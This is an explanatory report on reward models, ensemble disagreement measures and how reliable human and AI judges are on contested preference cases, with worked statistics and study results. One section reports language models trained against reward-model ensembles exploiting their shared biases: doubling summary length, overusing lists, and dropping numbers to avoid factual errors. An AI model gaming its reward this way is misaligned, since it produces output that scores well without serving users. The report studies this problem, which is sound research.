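# How reliable human and AI judges are on the cases where reward models disagree

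## Reward models, judges and what reliability means

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a chat assistant. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce answers that score well. Developers also use reward models to rank outputs and filter data. Reward models are fast and cheap to run, but they are sometimes wrong. When several of them disagree about which of two answers is better, or when one gives an uncertain score, many systems pass the case to a judge that costs more, either a person or a large language model instructed to compare the answers. This is useful only if the judge is reliable enough on these hard cases.

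In this report, a judge is the human rater or AI model that gives that verdict, and a contested case is one on which reward models disagree or are unsure. Researchers have seldom tested judges directly on contested cases. Most studies use a stand-in, such as one reward model's low confidence, disagreement between AI judges, disagreement between people, or a benchmark section designed to be hard. These stand-ins may select different cases, so it matters which one a study used.

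### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The raw material is a pile of comparisons, each holding a prompt, the answer a rater preferred and the answer the rater turned down. People often find comparing easier than scoring, and they do it more dependably, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

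$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference, or margin, is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A margin of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty small over many thousands of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, presents this as the standard recipe.

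Only the margin enters the formula. Add 10 to both scores and nothing changes, so the zero point is arbitrary for every prompt separately. As Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, observe, two reward models can therefore give very different scores to the same answers and still express identical preferences. Disagreement worth the name concerns margins, or which answer wins. (Some reward models skip the separate scores and take both answers at once, producing the margin directly. Xu and colleagues use one of these.)

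A margin near zero is ambiguous. Raters may be divided over answers like these, in which case the uncertainty is irreducible and more data would only confirm an even split. Or the network may have seen few such answers in training, in which case its prediction is a guess that better data would improve, and the uncertainty is reducible. Xu and colleagues argue that a strong judge can help with reducible uncertainty but can do little about the irreducible kind. This seems broadly right, because there may be no correct verdict to find when the label itself varies from person to person. A large margin can also be unreliable, since on unfamiliar answers it is an extrapolation.

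### What the judges do, and what they cost

Human raters are usually paid workers who compare or score answers under written instructions. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, an early and influential use of RLHF, researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers acknowledging that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A rater judging an unusual case is therefore partly applying someone else's rules, which may not cover that case.

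An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), the judge first writes an analysis, then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. A reward model turns the text into a number in a single pass, without writing anything.

That difference accounts for most of the time judging takes. On the 2,985 answer pairs of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, Xu and colleagues' reward model needed 107 seconds. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, brought the total to 1,113 seconds. People are far slower. Son and colleagues' raters took about 150 seconds per answer, so one person scoring both answers in all 2,985 pairs would need some 250 hours. Their task was not quite the same, but the estimate is reliable to an order of magnitude. Training requires far more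 comparisons than a benchmark does: one short run by Xu and colleagues, on about 20,000 prompts, involved well over 100,000.

This leads to the idea of saving the judge for the hard cases. When Xu and colleagues sorted benchmark pairs by how uncertain their single reward model was, its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. If errors are concentrated in the uncertain pairs, the money for judging should be spent on those pairs. But this assumes that the judge does well on them, which needs evidence. A case may be hard for a reward model because of some quirk of its training, or because the two answers are nearly equal in quality, which would make it hard for any judge.

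### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

People who call a judge reliable may mean that it gets the right answer, that it agrees with other judges, or that it gives the same verdict when asked again. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard 1980 book on content analysis, called these accuracy, reproducibility and stability, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020). AI researchers usually call them accuracy, agreement and self-consistency. A judge can do well on any one of them and badly on another.

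Accuracy is how often a judge's verdict matches a gold label, the answer a study treats as correct, so it depends heavily on where the labels came from. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 AI judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer human experts preferred, and JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 84.9% and 84.1%, but 96.4% and 66.4% on JudgeBench. With only the preference labels, the two would have looked equally accurate. Preference labels can also be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A judge that picks the correct answer is then scored as wrong.

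Agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict, whether or not it is right. High agreement can come from a shared bias or from instructions that oversimplify the task, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*. Low agreement can reflect real ambiguity rather than careless work. Agreement also determines which cases reach a benchmark. Two people scored each answer in Son and colleagues' dataset on a five-point scale, and the researchers dropped answers whose scores differed by more than one point. This filter is sensible, but accuracy on the remaining answers doesn't show how accurate a judge would be on the dropped ones.

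Self-consistency is how often a judge repeats its own verdict, and for people the rate is lower than one might expect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants redid 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. The study used only the strong preferences to test its models. A slight preference reflects one person's doubt, so it is only a proxy for a case where reward models disagree.

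How often raters repeat their own verdicts limits how accurate they can be. Suppose a rater choosing between two answers picks one of them with probability p each time, independently. Two sessions then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. Ignoring ties, such a rater could match a fixed gold label at most about 80% of the time, however good the label is. For the slight preferences, the same calculation gives a limit of 71%.

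People may sometimes rate an answer without having a preference about it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case, chosen from the inconsistent ones, but it is unclear what a reward model should learn from those ratings.

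How consistently an AI judge repeats its own verdicts depends heavily on its settings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each, with a good deal of randomness in the output. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and on one question 56% did. Norman and colleagues set the randomness to zero, and most of their judges repeated themselves almost perfectly, though the average repeat score was lower on the harder JudgeBench (0.911) than on MT-Bench (0.943).

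Near-perfect repetition is weak evidence of quality. A judge that always chose the answer in first position would never contradict itself. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, showed a similar pattern in Norman and colleagues' tests. Its repeat score was 0.992, but when the researchers showed every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that, of two small judges scoring single answers, the one that repeated its exact score 97.3% of the time tracked human ratings less closely than the one that did so 92.3% of the time.

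### Why raw agreement misleads

Two raters who both say "fine" to nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

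A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

A legal dataset shows how much difference correcting for chance makes. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges label 1,139 answers to criminal law questions for faithfulness, meaning whether the supplied legal passages fully supported, partly supported, failed to support or contradicted the answer. Any two judges gave the same label 84.3% of the time on average, but 86% of the answers carried the label "fully supported". Two judges assigning that label at random at that rate would both choose it about 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86), and the rarer labels bring chance agreement to 74.7%. Kappa is therefore (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 0.38, a mediocre result. (With four judges, the researchers used Fleiss' version of kappa, which has the same form.) On whether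 the answers were legally correct, the same judges agreed 94.2% of the time with the same chance level, which gives a good kappa of 0.77.

This matters for contested cases because most of the raw agreement comes from easy cases, which are the majority, while the cases that need a judge are among the rest.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when judges accept almost everything. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a person's stated preferences, one human checker accepted all 200 pairs of situations and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. With only one rejection, we can't tell whether the checkers would recognise pairs that should be rejected, so the low kappa isn't evidence that they were bad judges.

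Chance agreement does not explain every gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues report that judges matching about 85% of MT-Bench labels have a kappa near 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement of about one third. But with those inputs, the kappa formula gives 0.78. Their raw figure excludes the comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa presumably includes them, which would explain much of the drop.

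### Two questions about the same judge

How often is the judge right on contested cases? And is it right more often there than the reward model whose verdict it replaces? It is tempting to treat an answer to one as an answer to both. Take two invented batches of 100 contested cases each:

| Batch | Judge right | Reward model right |
|---|---|---|
| Coding answers | 60 | 48 |
| Chat answers | 85 | 90 |

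The judge is worth using on the coding answers because it corrects a net 12 cases, even though it performs poorly by ordinary standards. It performs fairly well on the chat answers, but using it there costs money and results in five fewer correct cases.

Published results can show a similar pattern. On the chat section of RewardBench, Xu and colleagues' reward model was right 95.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95.5%, so using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge offered no gain. On the hard section of RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets correct content against misleading style, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, which is below chance, and DeepSeek-R1 78.9%. The judge was 34 points more accurate but still wrong on about one case in five. The benchmark's designers chose those hard cases, so they too are a proxy for cases where reward models disagree.

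When two reward models pick opposite answers and one answer is correct, exactly one of the models is right, so their accuracies on these cases average 50%. A judge with 55% accuracy beats that average but may still be much less accurate than the better of the two models. Using the better model instead requires knowing which one it is.

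## How disagreement among reward models is measured and which cases it selects

Systems that pass cases to a judge mostly use finer measures of disagreement than whether two reward models pick opposite answers. The measure used largely determines which cases the judge gets.

### Votes, margins and distance

The simplest measure is a vote. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, trained an ensemble, meaning a group of reward models that learn the same task. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt, and each model voted for the answer it scored highest. If a share p_j of the models votes for answer j, the disagreement is the vote entropy:

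$$VE = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy of the votes is zero when they are unanimous and grows as they scatter. With three models and two answers, a 2–1 split gives 0.64. The researchers divided each batch of prompts at the point that best separated high entropies from low ones, so whether a prompt counted as contested depended on the rest of its batch. Contested prompts were fairly common, since the system requested 43% to 49% as many verdicts as a baseline that requested verdicts on every prompt.

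A vote ignores how far apart the scores are, while margins keep that information. If model m gives two answers the margin d_m, then an ensemble of M models has this mean and standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(d_m-\hat\mu\right)^2}$$

Some researchers divide by M − 1 in the second formula, which doesn't change the ranking of cases. Computing these statistics on raw scores is riskier, because each model's zero point is arbitrary. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by penalising their models during training for scores that drifted from zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

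With only one reward model, the cheapest signal is a small margin. Xu and colleagues used a different one, the distance between a case and the training data. Their reward model represents each pair of answers as a list of numbers, φ, and computes

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

The matrix Σ summarises the training pairs. It is small in directions where the training data has many examples and large where it has few, and λ sets the scale. A familiar pair therefore has a u close to 1, and an unfamiliar pair has a higher u. Two nearly identical answers to a familiar question would have a low u and a margin near zero, so the margin would flag them but u would not.

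Ensemble signals can come apart in the same way. Here are three invented cases, each with margins from three models:

| Case | Margins | Mean | Standard deviation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 3–0 |
| B | 6, 1, 5 | 4 | 2.16 | 3–0 |
| C | 3, −2, 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 2–1 |

If we can pay for only one judge call, choosing the case with the smallest mean margin gives A, and choosing by vote gives C. The standard deviation of the margins can't separate B from C, although in B all three models prefer the same answer and differ only over how much better it is. If we first convert the margins to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard deviation is 0.12 for B and 0.38 for C, which makes C the clear choice. Two teams that both say they select by ensemble disagreement could therefore send their judges quite different cases.

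### Origins in active learning

Researchers first developed most of these signals for active learning, which selects examples for people to label so that a model learns more from each label. Query by committee, which dates from 1992, selects the examples on which a committee of models disagrees most. Uncertainty sampling selects those about which a single model is least confident. Active learning usually assumes that the labels are correct, or at least that their noise is tolerable. But labellers can often be wrong about a case that would be very informative if labelled correctly.

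*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the founding papers of RLHF, used disagreement among reward models to choose which cases people would judge. Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict the winner, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that, compared with random selection, "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say it helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues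 also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, at the same rate for every pair, which is doubtful if the selection favours hard pairs.

Gleave and Irving tried the same approach on language, using human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and kept the one that looked most informative, until they had 4,096. Neither ensemble variance nor uncertainty sampling did significantly better than picking at random. To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each case directly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained language model.

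Singhal and colleagues had more success. In all three of their paired runs, sending high-disagreement prompts to a judge worked better than sending the same share of prompts chosen at random. But the judge was another reward model, which gave consistent verdicts and also graded the results. Christiano and colleagues' comparison with random selection also used simulated answers, computed from the task's true reward. Both favourable results therefore come from simulated judges, while the unfavourable one comes from human labels. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to human error, but neither favourable result shows how well a real judge does on the selected cases.

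### Separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty

Suppose two reward models each give answer A a 50% chance of winning in one case, while in another case one model gives A 95% and the other gives it 5%. The average is 50% in both cases. In the first, the models agree that the outcome is a toss-up, which suggests irreducible uncertainty. In the second, they are nearly certain of opposite outcomes, so at least one has learned something wrong, which suggests that more data would help.

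Ensemble disagreement detects the second situation. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study of models that predict physical motion, describes it as a signal that shrinks as the models gain the missing knowledge and isn't meant to capture randomness in the process itself. To detect the first situation, Singhal and colleagues averaged the entropy of each model's prediction and dropped pairs that scored above 0.6. A single model exceeds that level when its probability is between about 29% and 71%. Turning this filter off made only a small difference.

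Even if reward models agree that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, the case may not be a toss-up. Reward models that can't follow a proof may give equal scores to a correct version and a subtly broken one, while a judge that can check the proof could easily tell them apart. The usual training data don't help much, because a single label records which answer won but not by how much. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that the model has to infer the strength of a preference by generalising from other comparisons. They add weak evidence of strength, such as how quickly the rater chose. Quick choices tend to go with strong preferences, but some raters are faster than others, so the method compares times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one rater.

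Asking several people about each case measures human disagreement more directly than a margin does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps the spread across models separate from the spread across human annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several annotators per comparison to test reward models that predict a spread as well as a score. The extra labels are expensive, but a margin alone can miss cases where people disagree.

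### Ten reward models and GPT-4

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each in a different random order. For each pair of answers, they computed the mean and standard deviation across the models of the margin, which is the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected. The mean was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher in those pairs, even though they had trained on the raters' labels for them.

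The researchers then sorted held-out pairs by mean margin, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, relabel them.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 matched the human label |
|---|---|
| Most positive margins | 95.6% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Most negative margins | 16.4% |

When the margin was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the original raters only slightly more than half the time. Cases selected for a judge because their margin is small are likely to include many like these.

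The standard deviation selected other cases. It was lowest and fairly flat in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. Two of the published examples help explain why. In one, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, and the rater preferred a refusal to an answer that gives one. The ten models' margins have a mean of 9.16 and a standard deviation of 0.99. No number in a set of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so every model preferred the refusal by at least 6.2. In the other, the prompt asks for help with a running routine, and both answers ask what the person wants. The mean is 0.0027 and the standard deviation is only 0.22, but margins with that mean can't spread that far unless some are negative, so the models must have split over the winner. Selecting by standard deviation would send the address case to a judge first, although its winner isn't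 in dispute. Selecting by small mean margin, or by a vote among the models, would send the running case first. Selecting cases where the models disagree is therefore different from selecting cases where the margin is small, and the cases selected for disagreement depend on whether it is measured over the winner or over the size of the margin.

When a new case has a large margin but no human label yet, nobody can tell whether it belongs with the most positive margins or the most negative. Assuming GPT-4 always chose a side, it agreed with the reward models on 95.6% of the pairs at one end and 83.6% at the other, so as a judge it would seldom have overruled them at either end.

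### Wrong labels or a shared bias?

The 16.4% may reflect mistakes by the raters that the reward models and GPT-4 both detected. It may instead reflect a preference, perhaps for polish or length, that the reward models and GPT-4 share but the raters did not have.

Some evidence supports the first reading, which Wang and colleagues favour. Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time with the crowd workers who labelled this kind of data, so many of the labels could be wrong. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the pairs with the lowest margins and retrained, accuracy on their validation data improved. But two of the three validation sets in their fuller comparison depend on GPT-4's labels, so a bias that GPT-4 shares with the reward models would look like an improvement there. On the third, which kept the original human labels, the models trained without any correction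 scored higher. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noisy labels, but the same result would appear if GPT-4 simply had different preferences from the raters.

Deliberately planting errors avoids this circularity. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 40% of the labels in a training set at random and then looked at the 40% of pairs that their reward model fitted worst. Of these, 78% had flipped labels and 22% had correct ones, whereas picking pairs at random would have found 40% flipped. Reward models can evidently reject wrong labels they were trained on. Random flips are probably easier to catch than real mistakes, though, because real mistakes follow patterns that a reward model can learn, such as tired raters choosing the longer answer.

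Most of the labels in Wang and colleagues' most negative group are probably wrong, but the exact number can't be determined from the GPT-4 figures. Having several people relabel those 500 pairs would show how many are wrong.

### Four kinds of contested case

Whether a better judge could help depends on why the case is contested, and there are at least four possible reasons.

Reward models disagree in some cases because of mislabelled training data. If raters often rewarded confident wrong answers, each model will have learned that bias to a different degree, and the models may disagree when they score a similar answer. A judge that can identify the right answer can correct this, provided it doesn't have the same bias.

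Others are near-ties, like the two replies about running. Their quality is so similar that a better judge would add little, and choosing the worse one does no great harm. Paying for a verdict is mostly a waste, and using it as a confident training label may be worse, because it trains a model on a difference that isn't there.

A judge is most likely to outperform the reward models on unfamiliar inputs, where the uncertainty is reducible and the judge may have broader knowledge or be able to work through the problem. Xu and colleagues built their distance signal for such inputs, and using it to choose which cases to send to a judge worked better than choosing the same number at random.

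Finally, people may want different things, such as a blunt answer or a gentle one, in which case no single verdict is correct. A good judge could still recognize such a case, or estimate what most people would choose, but someone has to decide first whose preferences count.

The signals don't sort cases neatly into these kinds. A high standard deviation may come from bad labels or unfamiliar inputs. A small margin may reflect a near-tie, divided public opinion, or a difference the reward model can't detect. Zhang and colleagues separated cases somewhat better by tracking the model's loss on each training pair over time. Pairs with persistently high losses often seemed to contradict human values. Other pairs had fluctuating losses and nearly random predictions, and when the researchers inspected these by hand, they found a number in which people also struggle to tell the two responses apart.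 Computing a loss requires a label, so this method works for cleaning training data but not for new, unlabeled cases.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

All the ensemble signals depend on different models making different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with 25 reward models per task and model size, built from five pretraining runs with five separate fine-tuning runs on each. On familiar data, the 25 models performed almost identically. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model had to pick the best of 16 new outputs, two models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they scored each other's top picks too highly. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times takes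 less compute than pretraining several models, but the resulting ensemble will tend to show too little disagreement.

Separate pretraining runs did not remove the shared mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to score well with these ensembles and found five undesirable behaviors that every member rewarded. In the summary data, for example, people had preferred slightly longer summaries. All the reward models learned to favor length, and the language model came to write summaries twice as long. A chat assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. A model trained to write factually accurate summaries made them short and left out numbers, since a summary with few details contains little that can be wrong.

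Training data constrain reward models on answers similar to those in the data, especially near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers. Nothing constrains the models far from the data, and models that learned the same tendency from the same examples will extend it in the same direction. Disagreement shows only whether the models extrapolate differently, so if they are all wrong in the same way, they vote unanimously by a large margin and no judge sees the case.

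Later work has improved ensembles without removing the problem. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten models trained independently on the same data still score the same benchmark answers differently, and not just by a constant shift. This shows that the models disagree, but not how much of their error the disagreement covers. Zhang and colleagues found that combining two independently trained models raised accuracy on RewardBench only from 66.5% to 68.8%. When two models were trained together, each choosing the more trustworthy examples for the other, the better one reached 77.6% by itself. Cleaner training data seems to have helped much more than adding a second, similar model.

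*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods of estimating uncertainty. No method performed best in every case, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to their being more overconfident. An overconfident model's uncertainty estimates are a poor basis for deciding when a judge is needed, even if the model is more often right.

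Measuring how far an input is from the training data could catch some of the errors that ensembles miss. A summary twice the usual length, for example, is far from the training data however highly the models score it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research in this direction. But distance doesn't help when raters made the same mistake throughout the training data, because the inputs are then close to that data and the models agree. Finding the error would take a judge, ideally from outside the original pool of raters, checking a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

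## Cases on which people themselves want different answers

When informed people read the same two answers carefully and prefer different ones, a judge has no correct verdict to match. Developers usually have several raters compare the answers and label the one with more votes "preferred". Accuracy on such a case then measures how well the judge predicts the majority choice of a small group.

A small panel's majority is an unreliable guide to what most raters prefer. If 60% of all raters favor answer A, a random panel of three will still give B the majority about 35% of the time. Even a correct majority label doesn't show how narrow the majority was. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of raters on the majority side in several datasets: 84% for summaries of Reddit posts, 74% for the chat answers in HelpSteer2,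 and only 63% for those in MultiPref, another chat dataset. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would still disagree with individual MultiPref raters 37% of the time.

Picking a single winner can also hide that people would have accepted either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could reasonably be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority, and a single label would have kept only one of them.

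Participants accepted 65% of the answers they read. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers, which is close to the 79% observed. The 79% does show that raters will often accept several answers when they don't have to choose one, but not that cultural differences explain why. For that, the researchers rely on the participants' written reasons.

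### Why raters split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Two Minds Better Than One*, examined why raters disagree about chat answers in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked a significant preference, a slight preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang's team treated the difference between the scores as the preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, so the team put them back.

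A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters chose opposite winners and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones, was low in both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

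To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then tested the categories by labeling 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
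| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the assistant says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the second explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 prompt, the user tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the assistant describes itself in the first person as a server, while in the other it displays a command prompt. Both fit the instruction, so a rater's choice depends on what they think the user wanted.

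Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as style, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and concluded that most reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. The evidence for the finding is better than the evidence for the conclusion. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, and they have no category for careless raters. Since most pairs of answers differ in length or format, a careless vote could easily look like a difference in taste. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of about 0.59 for both datasets.

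### Small margins do not find the split cases

Reward models could still be useful here if they gave small margins to pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using a small margin from a single reward model as the warning sign. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly drawn strongly diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly drawn pair from the rest. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

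The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model among the best available at the time, scored lowest. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority label made margins smaller overall but did not help identify the diverging pairs.

Near-ties are probably part of the reason. One reward model's predicted helpfulness scores for two HelpSteer2 answers differed by an average of 0.86 points when most raters called a tie, 1.34 when raters strongly diverged, and 1.57 when they agreed on a winner. A search for small gaps would therefore find near-ties before strong disagreements. A reward model may also learn that raters on average like detail, and then score the 356-word necklace answer much higher even though half the raters may find it tiresome.

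AI judges behaved much like the reward models. The team gave one judge the standard comparison prompt from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. The prompt allows ties, and the team counted how often the judge picked a winner.

| Pairs on which raters | MultiPref: judge named a winner | HelpSteer2: judge named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
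| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people diverged as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named one somewhat less often for diverging pairs overall, but not for the strongly diverging ones. We can't tell from these figures how often the judge sided with the majority, or whether a reward model would have done so more often.

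When raters disagreed over whether the assistant should comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it favored those that recommended professional help and usually rejected those that simply said the assistant was unable to help. On ambiguous prompts from another dataset, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers covering several interpretations and 6.94 to answers asking the user to clarify. A developer may have good reasons to want an assistant that refuses or asks for clarification, and many raters would support that policy, but training on these verdicts would push against it.

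Contested cases overlap less than one would assume with split cases, where people want different answers. If a case counts as contested because the reward model's margin is small, strong splits should be about as common among contested cases as they are overall, or slightly less common. Many other splits never reach a judge, because the reward model confidently favors one side. Wang and colleagues found low agreement between GPT-4 and human raters on cases with near-zero margins, but this may be due more to near-ties than to divided opinion.

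This test did not cover disagreement among several reward models, which might track human disagreement better. In image classification, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and disagreement among people labeling the same images. Disagreement among similarly accurate models tracked human disagreement only modestly better. People disagree about blurry images and about necklaces for different reasons, so these numbers may not carry over to reward models.

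Asking an AI model to predict the split directly does not work well on chat answers either. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models of many sizes to estimate what share of raters would choose each label. On a random sample from HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23, compared with 0.46 on a hate speech dataset. On HelpSteer2 cases selected because the minority held between a third and a half of the votes, the best model's estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, while answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17.

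Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse on these closely divided cases than ordinary chat models. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples from the hate speech and emotion datasets to see why. The reasoning models tended to answer as if everyone would apply the instructions in the same way, while the chat models took more account of raters' different backgrounds. Training for single correct answers may improve a model's judgment of mathematics but make it worse at judging whether people will agree.

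### Predicting a spread of opinion

A single score per answer cannot separate a near-tie from a split. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a distribution. Each answer gets a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much raters differ about it. The difference between the two scores then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

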